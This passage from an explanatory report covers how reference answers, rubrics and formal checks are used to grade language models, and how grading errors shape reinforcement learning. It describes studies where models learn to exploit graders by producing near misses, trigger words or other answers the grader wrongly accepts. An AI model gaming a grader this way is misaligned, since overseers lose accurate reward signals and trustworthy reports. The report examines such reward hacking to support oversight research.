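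A grader could also judge answers by the reference and report any doubts about it separately, as Krumdick and colleagues' human graders did. This keeps the verdicts consistent and gives the developer a list of references to check. A language model could do the same, although GPT-4o's behaviour on SciQ suggests that some models would struggle to keep their doubts out of the verdict.

### Repairing the references

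Listing several acceptable answers works well for alternative solutions and synonyms, but it doesn't correct a wrong reference. A longer list also gives the grader more chances to accept a wrong answer. If the grader wrongly matches an answer to any given reference 3% of the time, and these errors are independent, it will match a wrong answer to at least one of five references 14% of the time.

Several references are more useful for finding errors if different people write them without seeing one another's work. If two experts are each wrong on 8% of questions, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.64% and at least one on about 15%. A third expert could then look only at the questions on which the two disagree. But experts who studied the same textbooks will share some mistakes, and those won't show up as disagreements. Writing two references also roughly doubles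 the time required, which is considerable when each takes an hour, as in the finance study.

It takes less work to look for wrong references only among the questions whose answers the grader rejects, especially if the answerer is a strong model. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 questions have wrong references, and that an answerer is right 90% of the time and never repeats a reference's mistake. A grader that always follows the reference and makes no matching errors will reject 172 answers, including those to all 80 questions with wrong references. If the answerer is right only 30% of the time, the grader will reject 724 answers, and the same 80 questions will be much harder to find among them.

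Zhai and colleagues used a version of this method. They had several leading models attempt each question eight times, and treated consistent failure by strong models as a reason for experts to recheck the question. They did not treat agreement among models as proof, since models can share a misconception. The method also misses mistakes that the answerer shares with the reference. If GPT-4 wrote the reference and a closely related model makes the same sign error, the two answers match and nobody rechecks the question.

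A model's confidence can also help identify faulty questions and references. On the questions that Zhai and colleagues later revised, GPT-5.2 had often stated high confidence in answers that the grader marked wrong. After the revisions, its calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 63 to 28. A confident answer that contradicts the reference is therefore worth rechecking. Low confidence is a much weaker sign of a badly worded question, since fixing the wording raised average confidence by only about 2 to 11 points, depending on the model.

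Experts still have to decide who is right. For the revisions, two independent teams each proposed corrections to a question, its solution and its answer, and a third group chose between them or combined them. This is expensive and can also introduce new problems. One revised question is about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one decides how much to accept. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when both models are the same. The original reference was "less than 1", because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. Unless the question specifies exact arithmetic, an answer that correctly describes real hardware will now be marked wrong.

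Some references can't be repaired because the experts can't settle the answer. Zhai and colleagues rated about two thirds to three quarters of the answers to flagged questions in physics, engineering and the humanities as uncertain, whereas they could usually decide in mathematics and biology. Removing the 689 questions that remained uncertain would make the benchmark more reliable, but it would also remove many of the questions that experts find hardest to judge, where they would most need help grading a model that knows more than they do.

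## Long answers: proofs, reports and rubrics

A question that asks for a proof includes the conclusion, so every candidate answer ends with the same claim, and a grader that compared only the final lines would accept them all. Suppose the question asks for a proof that the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*². A student who checks the first three cases and writes "and so on" ends with that claim without proving it. Comparing the steps doesn't work either, because two correct proofs may have no step in common. One student might use induction: if the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, makes (*n* + 1)². Another might draw an *n* by *n* square of dots and divide it into L-shaped layers of 1, 3, 5, ..., 2*n* − 1 dots.

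To grade a proof, the grader has to judge whether the argument is valid, which is closer to unaided grading than to matching. Grading a legal opinion or a financial report is similar, since two good ones may make different points. Instead of a short reference, developers can give the grader a reference solution, often with a marking scheme that lists the steps worth marks. They can also write a rubric, which lists separate criteria and doesn't require a reference answer, or a formal specification, which states the claim in a language that lets a program check the proof.

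### Judging proofs without a reference solution

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent olympiad problems. Human experts judged each of the 1,860 steps, spending an average of 90 minutes on a solution before colleagues reviewed their work. The experts had the official solutions, with a warning that each was only one valid approach, but the model graders saw only the problem and the candidate solution. A solution counted as valid only if every step was right, and the published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 were valid.

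In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), leading models of July 2026 graded 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. These graders had no reference solutions either. The table gives percentages for some of the graders in the two studies.

| Test | Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard2Verify | GPT-5 | 85.7 | 93.7 |
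| Hard2Verify | gpt-oss-120b | 88.1 | 79.7 |
| Hard2Verify | Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.6 | 58.9 |
| Hard2Verify | Qwen3 8B | 97.6 | 57.6 |
| Hard2Verify | GPT-4.1 | 97.6 | 20.3 |
| AdvancedMathBench | GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 |
| AdvancedMathBench | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 |
| AdvancedMathBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 |
| AdvancedMathBench | gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 38.7 |
| AdvancedMathBench | Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 |

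The left-hand figures make any grader that accepts nearly everything look better than it is. GPT-4.1 accepted 41 of the 42 valid solutions in Hard2Verify, but also 126 of the 158 invalid ones. Only a quarter of the solutions it accepted were valid, hardly more than the 21% in the whole set. GPT-5 accepted 36 of the valid solutions and 10 of the invalid ones.

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs in AdvancedMathBench but rejected only 38% of the invalid ones. Its *J* was about 0.34, the same as gpt-oss-120b's, although Opus is far better at writing proofs (on the undergraduate problems, Opus scored 59.0 points and gpt-oss-120b scored 20.5).

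Two features of this test make the graders look worse than they would in ordinary use. Kong and colleagues kept the proofs on which a smaller model gave different verdicts across repeated attempts, so the set leaves out the easy cases. That may be why gpt-oss-120b rejected twice as many invalid solutions in Hard2Verify. Kong and colleagues also labelled a proof invalid if it contained any error, even an easily repaired slip in notation, so some of the "invalid" proofs that Opus accepted may have contained only such slips.

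Other errors were serious but easy to miss. In one example, a model had to show that the circle is the shortest closed curve around a given area. It showed that a shortest curve, if one exists, must be a circle, and concluded that the circle is the shortest without showing that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest whole number. Any whole number above 1 has a larger square, so it can't be the largest, which leaves only 1. Since the claim about circles is true, a grader can't detect the gap by checking the conclusion.

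Skill at writing proofs seems to help a grader find such gaps. On 31 doctoral-level problems, Kong and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.78 between how well 11 models wrote proofs and how well they rejected invalid ones. Proof-writing skill had a correlation of only 0.21 with an overall grading score that also counted accepting valid proofs. GPT-5.5 wrote the best proofs but graded too strictly. In 94 of the 95 valid proofs it rejected, it treated something harmless, such as a conventional omission, as a real error.

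Graders can also reject an invalid proof for the wrong reason. GPT-5 rejected 93.7% of the invalid solutions in Hard2Verify, but it correctly identified the first wrong step in only 62.7% of them when Pandit and colleagues asked for it.

Pandit and colleagues are nevertheless fairly optimistic about weaker graders. They had the three answering models grade their own solutions, and the share of steps a model judged correctly was nearly always higher than the share it had got right when writing. They infer that a grader may not need to be as strong as the answerer. But a grader that approved every step without reading it would judge as many steps correctly as the answerer had got right. Beating that figure is a low bar, because a grader only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones.

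Pandit and colleagues found that a small grader, gpt-oss-20b, was much more accurate when set to reason for longer. Combining up to 16 of its quick verdicts by majority vote brought almost no improvement.

### What a reference solution and a marking scheme add

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct comparison. Experts gave 435 model-written proofs marks out of 7, as in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Six models then marked the same proofs with no help, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme, or with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and experts considered about 85% of the schemes good.

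A marking scheme splits one large judgment into several smaller ones. For example, the scheme for a problem about the roots of a polynomial gives 1 mark for reducing the problem to a simpler case, 2 for showing that two related polynomials must both lack the same power of *x*, 2 for deducing that a third polynomial lacks two consecutive powers, and 2 for proving that this is impossible if all the roots are real and different. The proof of the last point can either use calculus or count changes of sign. The scheme also lists work that earns no marks, such as working through specific examples.

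The table gives each grader's average error in marks.

| Grader | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Every grader improved with a reference solution, and more with a marking scheme. For DeepSeek-R1, the solution made almost no difference, but the scheme more than halved the error. GPT-4o gave an average of 2.6 marks too many without either, and 1.0 too many with the scheme.

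The scheme only partly closed the gap between weak and strong graders. The worst grader's average error was 1.3 marks larger than the best one's without help, and 0.8 larger with the scheme. With the scheme, GPT-4o came within one mark of the experts on only half the proofs, while two experts marking the same proof were within one mark of each other 87.5% of the time. On short answers, by contrast, a correct reference brought even some very small graders close to human agreement.

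Part of the improvement may come from the experts and the models using the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for the same problems, it agreed less with the experts.

The weaker graders also had trouble applying a grading scheme flexibly. Ma and colleagues told graders either to give equivalent credit for valid alternative methods or to follow the scheme strictly. The flexible instruction worked better for o3, and the strict one worked better for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A weaker grader may be most accurate on average when it treats the scheme as a checklist, but this is unfair to answers that use valid methods the scheme doesn't include. Even o3 sometimes rewarded solutions that copied the scheme's structure but made false central claims.

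A smaller model benefited much less from such help. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, asked Qwen3-30B-A3B whether proofs from recent competitions were valid. Of the proofs it accepted, 22.9% were valid, and adding a rubric for each problem raised this to only 24.5%. It accepted nearly all the valid proofs in both cases. A stricter prompt without a rubric raised the share to 57.6%, and the model still accepted 87% of valid proofs.

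The same kind of help worked well when the problems had final answers. Mahdavi and colleagues also had the model grade solutions to 19 hard problems with whole-number answers. Half of the solutions ended in the right number. With this help, the share of accepted solutions that were right rose from 60% to 92%, which implies that the false acceptance rate fell from about 44% to 7%. This is probably because the model now had a number to compare, whereas a model grading a proof with a rubric still has to find the flaw.

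The two studies are compatible if a marking scheme mainly helps a grader see how much of a proof is complete. That helps a lot when the grader awards marks out of 7, but much less when every step in the scheme seems to be present and one of them is subtly wrong.

*RefGrader* (2025) describes a grader that handles different methods of proof. It sorts several reference solutions into groups, picks the group most similar to the candidate, and uses it to look for errors and contradictions. Adding a similar solution improved most measures, even without a rubric. This helps only if someone has already written a similar proof, and a strong model may well produce a proof unlike any existing one.

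Kong and colleagues gave reference solutions only to a grader they had trained themselves. On 94 proofs, it accepted 79.4% of the valid ones and rejected 85.0% of the invalid ones, compared with 63.2% and 80.0% for GPT-5.5. The difference could come from the training rather than the references, or from a rule that the grader had to accept a proof in all eight attempts. The rule alone raised the rejection of invalid proofs from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered acceptance by only 2 points.

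Even experts judge proofs less reliably than short answers. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), the human graders saw a reference solution when there was one, could decline to judge a proof, and marked fewer than 3% as uncertain. Yet Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate that these verdicts are only about 90% accurate, so the graders must have been confident in many wrong verdicts. Mahdavi and colleagues also tested a rule that ignores the mathematics. It rejects any proof for a problem that mentions a triangle, and otherwise accepts proofs that contain a row of three hyphens, which OpenAI's better provers often put between sections. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1.

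### Rubrics for reports and advice

Outside mathematics, long answers rarely have a reference solution that covers everything worth including, so developers write rubrics. For *PRBench*, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) had 182 professionals write 1,100 questions in law and finance, with 10 to 30 criteria for each. Every criterion has a weight from −10 to 10, and negative weights penalise faults such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

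Each criterion must cover one point, have a yes-or-no answer, and contain all the information needed to apply it. The last requirement matters most for a weak grader. A grader can apply "The response gives the correct filing deadline" only if it knows the deadline, but it can apply "The response gives June 30 as the filing deadline" just by reading the response, because the rubric's author has supplied the date. A well-written criterion works as a short reference answer, so a good rubric turns the grading of one long answer into a series of matching problems.

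To choose a grader, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several models apply the criteria to responses from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 of the tasks. The experts' kappa with each other was 0.59. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini both averaged a kappa of about 0.60 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.54. GPT-5 is stronger than GPT-4.1 or o4-mini, so this is some evidence that a weaker grader can apply a rubric to a stronger model's responses about as consistently as a professional can.

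However, a kappa of 0.59 is not high for experts applying the same criteria, which were written to be objective. A grader can match it and still be wrong about many criteria. The rubrics are also imperfect. Independent experts who reviewed the criteria agreed that 93.9% were valid, which leaves about one disputed criterion per question.

A rubric also can't cover what its author didn't foresee. A strong model gets no credit for raising an important legal risk that no criterion mentions, and it may lose no points for inventing a court case if no criterion warns against it.

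### When different graders make the same mistakes

A single verdict on a criterion matters little if grading errors are random, because they tend to cancel out over many criteria and answers, but not if every grader misjudges the same answers in the same way.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) looked for such errors in nine sets of human judgments, on material ranging from chemistry answers to essays by learners of English. It compared Jev, a fast grader that returns probabilities and writes no reasoning, with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Because these graders are built so differently, they might make different mistakes.

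The graders mostly made the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 verdicts where Jev most confidently disagreed with the human label, 12 from each of seven sets. The three language models repeated Jev's verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated it 94.8% of the time. Combining the graders' verdicts did no better than using the best single grader.

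Some of these shared errors may be reasonable disagreements with the human labels. In the sets with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on answers the raters disagreed about. The models and the raters also had different instructions. On the learners' essays, the raters gave one of the top two levels in 36% of cases, while Jev and the three language models did so in at most 4%. The raters may have followed a convention that was missing from the models' criteria, and using more graders would not have supplied it.

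Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models used as graders carried about as much information as two independent votes. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If the errors of *n* graders have an average correlation ρ, their verdicts are worth about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. For nine graders to be worth two, ρ has to be about 0.44. With that correlation, no number of graders would be worth more than 1/0.44, or about 2.3. A developer who has people check a sample of verdicts should therefore include some unanimous ones.

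### Proofs that a computer can check

The grader of a formal proof doesn't have to understand the argument. In a language such as Lean, the author writes the claim and the proof so that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic, and a small program called a kernel checks each step. If a step concludes that *a* = *c*, for example, the kernel may only have to confirm that *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* have already been established, whatever *a*, *b* and *c* stand for.

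The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how long an answer can be. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how the prime numbers are spread out. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without stopping.

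A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. According to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), nobody had yet understood it. The certificate rests on four checks, which the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes:

1. *The formal statement is right.* It is the definition of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, which experts in number theory and Lean had examined carefully.
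2. *The code compiles.* Dozens of people built it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. *The code proves that statement.* Volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and relies only on Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the same.
4. *The proof is valid.* Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

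The kernels checked an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code, in case the original files contained malicious code. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also checked which axioms the proof assumes, because an author could add the hypothesis itself as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. One independent kernel checked the entire proof in less than 28 minutes.

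The third check is a kind of matching, with the formal statement as the reference. Unlike a reference answer, this statement doesn't contain the solution, so writing it didn't require knowing how to prove the hypothesis, or even whether it was true. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof.

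People still have to judge whether the formal statement means what they intended. That is manageable here because the statement is only a few lines long. It requires every zero of the zeta function to have real part 1/2, apart from the negative even integers and the point 1. It excludes 1 because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, and the zeta function is undefined there.

Conventions like this can easily mislead someone writing a formal statement. In Lean, 1/0 is 0, and so is 2 − 3 if both are natural numbers. The statement "subtracting 1 from a natural number and then adding 1 gives the number back" is false in Lean, because it fails for 0. A formal statement can also be too easy to prove. If its conditions contradict one another, as in a claim about every even prime greater than 2, a proof of any conclusion will pass the kernel.

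Such mistakes are common in sets of formal problems. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five sets produced 4,833 findings, 398 of which the auditors proved mechanically. Some statements were vacuous, which raised models' scores, and others were impossible to prove, which lowered them. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis had received far more expert attention than a typical benchmark problem does.

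When a model writes the formal statement, the main risk is that it mistranslates the answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates ordinary answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepted, 84.5% were correct, so about one in six was wrong even though a program had checked the proof.

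## What grading errors do when models are trained on the grades

When a developer trains a model on a grader's verdicts, wrong verdicts change the model, which then gives the grader different answers to judge.

In reinforcement learning, each response to a question earns a reward of 1 if the grader says it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The training program then subtracts the average reward for all responses to that question and divides by their standard deviation. If the grader accepts two of eight responses, those two score +1.73 and the other six score −0.58. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

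A false acceptance makes the model more likely to give a wrong answer, while a false rejection either makes a correct answer less likely or teaches the model nothing from that question. For example, if only one of the eight responses is right and the grader rejects it, every reward is 0 and the model has nothing to learn from.

Error rates measured on a fixed set of answers may not hold during training, because training changes the answers. Suppose a grader accepts every answer with a certain layout, and 3% of a model's wrong answers have it. The false acceptance rate is 3%. Training rewards those answers, so the layout becomes more common. Once half of the wrong answers have it, the rate is 50%, although the grader hasn't changed.

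*From Accuracy to Robustness* describes a grader that became more accurate on a fixed set of answers after training, but a worse source of rewards. Its developers trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to grade maths answers that an algebra program had not accepted. On the fixed set, it recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49% before this training, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But a model trained on its verdicts averaged at best 55.6% on six maths tests, compared with 57.3% for a model trained on the original grader's verdicts. According to Gupta and Joshi, the trained grader's rewards began to diverge from an independent check after about 450 training steps. Some graders accept answers with no content, and training can make such answers more common until they replace real ones.

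### Random errors

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls a grading error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on something else about the question or answer, such as the format. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but it can change the probability of a random error only by changing whether its answer is correct.

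With random errors, *J* (1 − *a* − *r*) is the difference between the average rewards for correct and wrong answers. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive an equation for how the share *w* of wrong responses to a question changes during training:

d*w*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) *w*²(1 − *w*)²

Here *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the model improves if *J* is above 0, learns nothing if it is 0, and gets worse if it is below 0. With a *J* of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader. By the same rule, training with the grader whose error rates are 3% and 5% would take only about 9% more steps. The equation also implies that a model that never answers a question correctly (*w* = 1) can't learn to answer it correctly this way, however good the grader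 is.

In experiments with Python programming, Rad and colleagues found the predicted change of direction at *J* = 0. But two graders with the same *J* had slightly different effects. Gupta and Joshi report that the model scored 20.8 after training without grading errors. With a *J* of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances.

The prediction that random errors affect only the speed of learning assumes unlimited training. In practice, developers stop training after a limited number of steps, and many penalise a model for moving too far from its original version. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors can lower final accuracy in either case.

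Some models tolerate a lot of noise. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and reversed every reward for a randomly chosen 40% of questions. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversals. With 50% reversed, *J* is 0 and training failed, as the equation predicts. But Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0% accuracy with only 30% reversed, even though *J* is then 0.4 and the equation predicts slower improvement.

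Qwen's result may reflect the model's existing abilities more than the effect of grading errors. Lv and colleagues also rewarded it for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking any answers, and it peaked at 70.2%. They infer that Qwen had already learned to reason and that this training mainly brought the ability out. A model that has to learn something new from its rewards may need much more accurate ones.

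How the errors are distributed matters too. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs and scored it by the share of tests its programs passed. Without errors, its best score averaged 0.900. Reversing all the rewards in 10% of groups lowered this only to 0.891, but reversing them for 10% of individual responses lowered it to 0.864, although *J* is 0.8 in both cases. Reversing a whole group still separates right answers from wrong ones, though it rewards the wrong ones, while reversing single responses mixes them. Lv and colleagues had reversed whole questions because they expected errors on single responses to do little harm. These results suggest the opposite, although the figure for single responses comes from only two runs.

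### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Egashira and colleagues studied systematic grading errors using arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program could always compute the right answer, they could deliberately add errors to the verdicts and still measure the model's true accuracy.

Systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. False rejections do more damage when the model can't avoid them, such as when a grader rejects every answer in one subject.

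False acceptances were more harmful. When the grader also accepted answers close to the right one, the model learned to produce such answers. By about step 50, the grader was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers. Almost every response then earned the same reward, and accuracy stopped improving well short of the level reached with error-free grading. A numerical tolerance that is too loose for the question could have the same effect.

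Egashira and colleagues then made the grader accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, either above or below. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, so the grader made fewer errors at the start of training, but the trained model ended up less accurate than with the two-sided grader. The one-sided rewards seem to have taught the model to overestimate or underestimate. A developer who chose between the two graders by their initial error rates would have picked the worse one.

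In another test, the grader accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% with error-free grading, 64.3% with one such word and 0.6% with another. The first word went along with ordinary, mostly correct working. The second went along with a style of answer in which the model made up its result. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by taking the responses that contain the word and averaging the scores that a perfect grader would have given them:

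*C* = (1/*n*) Σ *A*ᵢ

Here *n* is the number of responses that contain the word, and *A*ᵢ is the correct score of the *i*th such response, relative to the rest of its group. Suppose four of eight responses are right, so each right response scores +1 and each wrong one scores −1. If three responses contain the word and only one of them is right, *C* is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33. In a repeat of the test with many three-part phrases, common phrases with a negative *C* made training collapse, and common phrases with a positive *C* made it stall. Rare phrases with a negative *C* tended to disappear without doing harm.

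The *J* rule fails to predict this collapse. The grader never rejected a correct answer, so *r* was 0 and *J* could not fall below 0. By that rule, the model should have improved or at worst stayed the same.

Grading errors that arise naturally can do less harm than planted ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on 250 Python tasks, rewarding it either for passing each task's original tests (about three per task) or for passing about a hundred additional ones. The original tests accepted more wrong programs, which inflated the training rewards by 8.4 points. But on new tasks the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points, and Zhang estimates that the loss is probably no more than 0.75 points. The share of false acceptances did not grow over 400 training steps, probably because each faulty set of tests accepted wrong programs specific to its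 task, so the model had no trick it could use on other tasks. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still find one.

Wrong references also cause systematic errors, because the grader makes the same mistake every time the question comes up. Earlier research had suggested that training only on wrong references lowered accuracy by just 5% or so. According to a summary of later work by Zhu and Kang, from the investment firm Bridgewater (2026), many of those references were correct. With references that really were wrong, the loss was more than 9%. Gupta and Joshi found that average scores on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

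### Weak graders and strict rules

The clearest comparison of weak and strong graders as reward sources comes from programming. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with rewards from a language model that predicted whether each program would pass its tests, instead of running the tests. The trained model's score rose from 0.487 to a best of 0.704 with a 4B grader and 0.871 with a 30B grader, compared with 0.900 when the tests were run. With the 4B grader, the score peaked early and then fell to 0.652, while the grader's rewards kept rising. Both graders accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the programs the 4B grader accepted were less likely to be correct.

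Here the 4B grader was weaker than the model it was training, which is the case that matters for oversight. But Plesner and colleagues ran each comparison only once and say the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the gap. Predicting what a program will do is also much harder than matching a short answer to a reference, so a 4B grader with a reference could do considerably better.

Yan and colleagues, who built one of the two VerifyBench tests, provide evidence on graders that do have references. Gupta and Joshi report that training a model with graders that were at most 81% accurate made it worse, while training with graders that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B score close to those two figures on Yan and colleagues' ordinary test, so if the training results use the same measure of accuracy, the accuracy a grader needs for training to help lies somewhere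 between the scores of those two small models.

Rule-based graders seldom accept wrong answers, but they reject many correct ones. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 maths responses that a widely used grading program had rejected, and found that 38.5% were correct. Early in training, the program rejected every response to about half of the questions, although the responses were all wrong for only about 35%. The model therefore learned nothing from many questions that it could sometimes answer.

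Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5B model to recheck the program's rejections, which added 6% overhead to training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.5% on four maths tests when trained with these rechecks, compared with 51.8% when trained on the program's grades alone. Nearly all of that gain came from one test whose answers are hard to grade by rule, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The average on the other three rose by only 0.2 points, but the rule-based program also graded those tests, so it may have missed some of the improvement.

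### Safeguards

Most safeguards have evidence behind them for only one kind of error, as Gupta and Joshi's survey makes clear.

| Safeguard | Errors tested against | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Training the grader on negative examples | False acceptances that a model had learned to trigger | New searches still find wrong answers that the grader accepts |
| Rules first, then a language model | False rejections by rules | The language model can add false acceptances |
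| Auditing answers before or during training | Faulty code tests and wrong references | Covers only what people check |
| Using a trusted grader for some steps | Deliberately added false acceptances | Needs a grader that is nearly always right |
| Correcting rewards for known error rates | Random errors and false rejections caused by format | Failed when the references were wrong |

A developer can collect wrong answers that a grader accepts, label them as wrong and train the grader on them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced the average number of false acceptances in a training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred without it. A new search still found weaknesses, with false acceptance rates of 9% to 31%. The choice of examples probably matters, since the 1.5B maths grader became easier to exploit after training on ordinary graded answers.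 *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that graders trained to give only a verdict were harder to fool than those that wrote their reasoning first.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, having a language model recheck the answers that rules rejected raised average accuracy after training from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training for longer with rules alone did not close the gap. But a model under training can still exploit this arrangement by writing something that the rules reject and the language model accepts, as happened with the 1.5B grader. Xu and colleagues' small grader also rechecks answers that rules rejected, and its false acceptance rate is unknown.

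Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the additional ones, using written rules and human decisions on disputed cases. Only about 48% were clearly wrong, so the raw count would have made the problem look about twice as large as it was. A less laborious check before training, using 16 sample programs per task, predicted well which tasks would later reward wrong programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false acceptances.

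During training, a developer could regularly check a small random sample of the answers that were accepted as matching a reference. If a model has learned a trick that accounts for 10% of its accepted answers, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one example. The person checking still has to recognise that the answer is wrong, which is easy if it doesn't match the reference and much harder if the reference itself is wrong.

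Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with an error-free one at regular intervals. When the errors would only have stalled learning, using the error-free grader on one step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy. Preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the model kept triggering false acceptances but learned to do so in responses that were also correct. The faulty grader's rewards then looked perfect, and the model could learn only from the error-free grader.

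## From reference matching to scalable oversight: the argument premise by premise

The error-free grader that rescued Egashira and colleagues' training runs was a program that could compute every answer. Someone overseeing a model more capable than any person has nothing like it for most tasks. But weak graders do well enough with a correct reference that matching might still do much of the work of oversight. The hopeful argument has four premises:

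1. A weak grader with a correct reference can grade a strong model.
2. People can obtain correct references for enough of the tasks that matter.
3. Good behaviour that a model learns or shows on tasks with references carries over to tasks without them.
4. An answer that matches the reference is what the overseer wants.

Tests by Krumdick and colleagues support the first premise fairly well for short answers. The main objection comes from Zhou and colleagues, who found that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch, but their graders had no references. Nobody has yet properly tested whether a reference solves this problem. If it does, the remaining difficulty lies in the other premises, because a reference requires someone to already know the answer.

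### Where references for hard tasks come from

An expert with an hour can often answer a question that a grader can't judge in a few seconds. Krumdick and colleagues' finance references took about an hour each. At that rate, one person would need about 124 working years to write references for the 248,000 problems that Aggarwal and colleagues used for training. Auditing a model takes far fewer references, and 200 would take about 200 hours. Expert references therefore take too long to write for most training, but are feasible for audits.

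More time doesn't help if the experts share a mistaken assumption. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that most nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. A panel of those physicists would have written a confident and wrong reference. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear success criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about a more capable one.

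Other references become available if researchers wait. Anyone can look up next month's inflation rate in a few weeks, for example. Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing the same with research: give a model a problem whose solution appeared after its training data ends, and compare its conclusions with the published result. The overseer doesn't have to be cleverer than the model to do this. But researchers have to keep finding new problems, because a newer model may have read the solutions to the old ones. A single outcome is also weak evidence about a forecast, since a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance isn't wrong just because it doesn't happen. And waiting is too dangerous for some questions, such as whether a model would cause serious harm if it had the opportunity.

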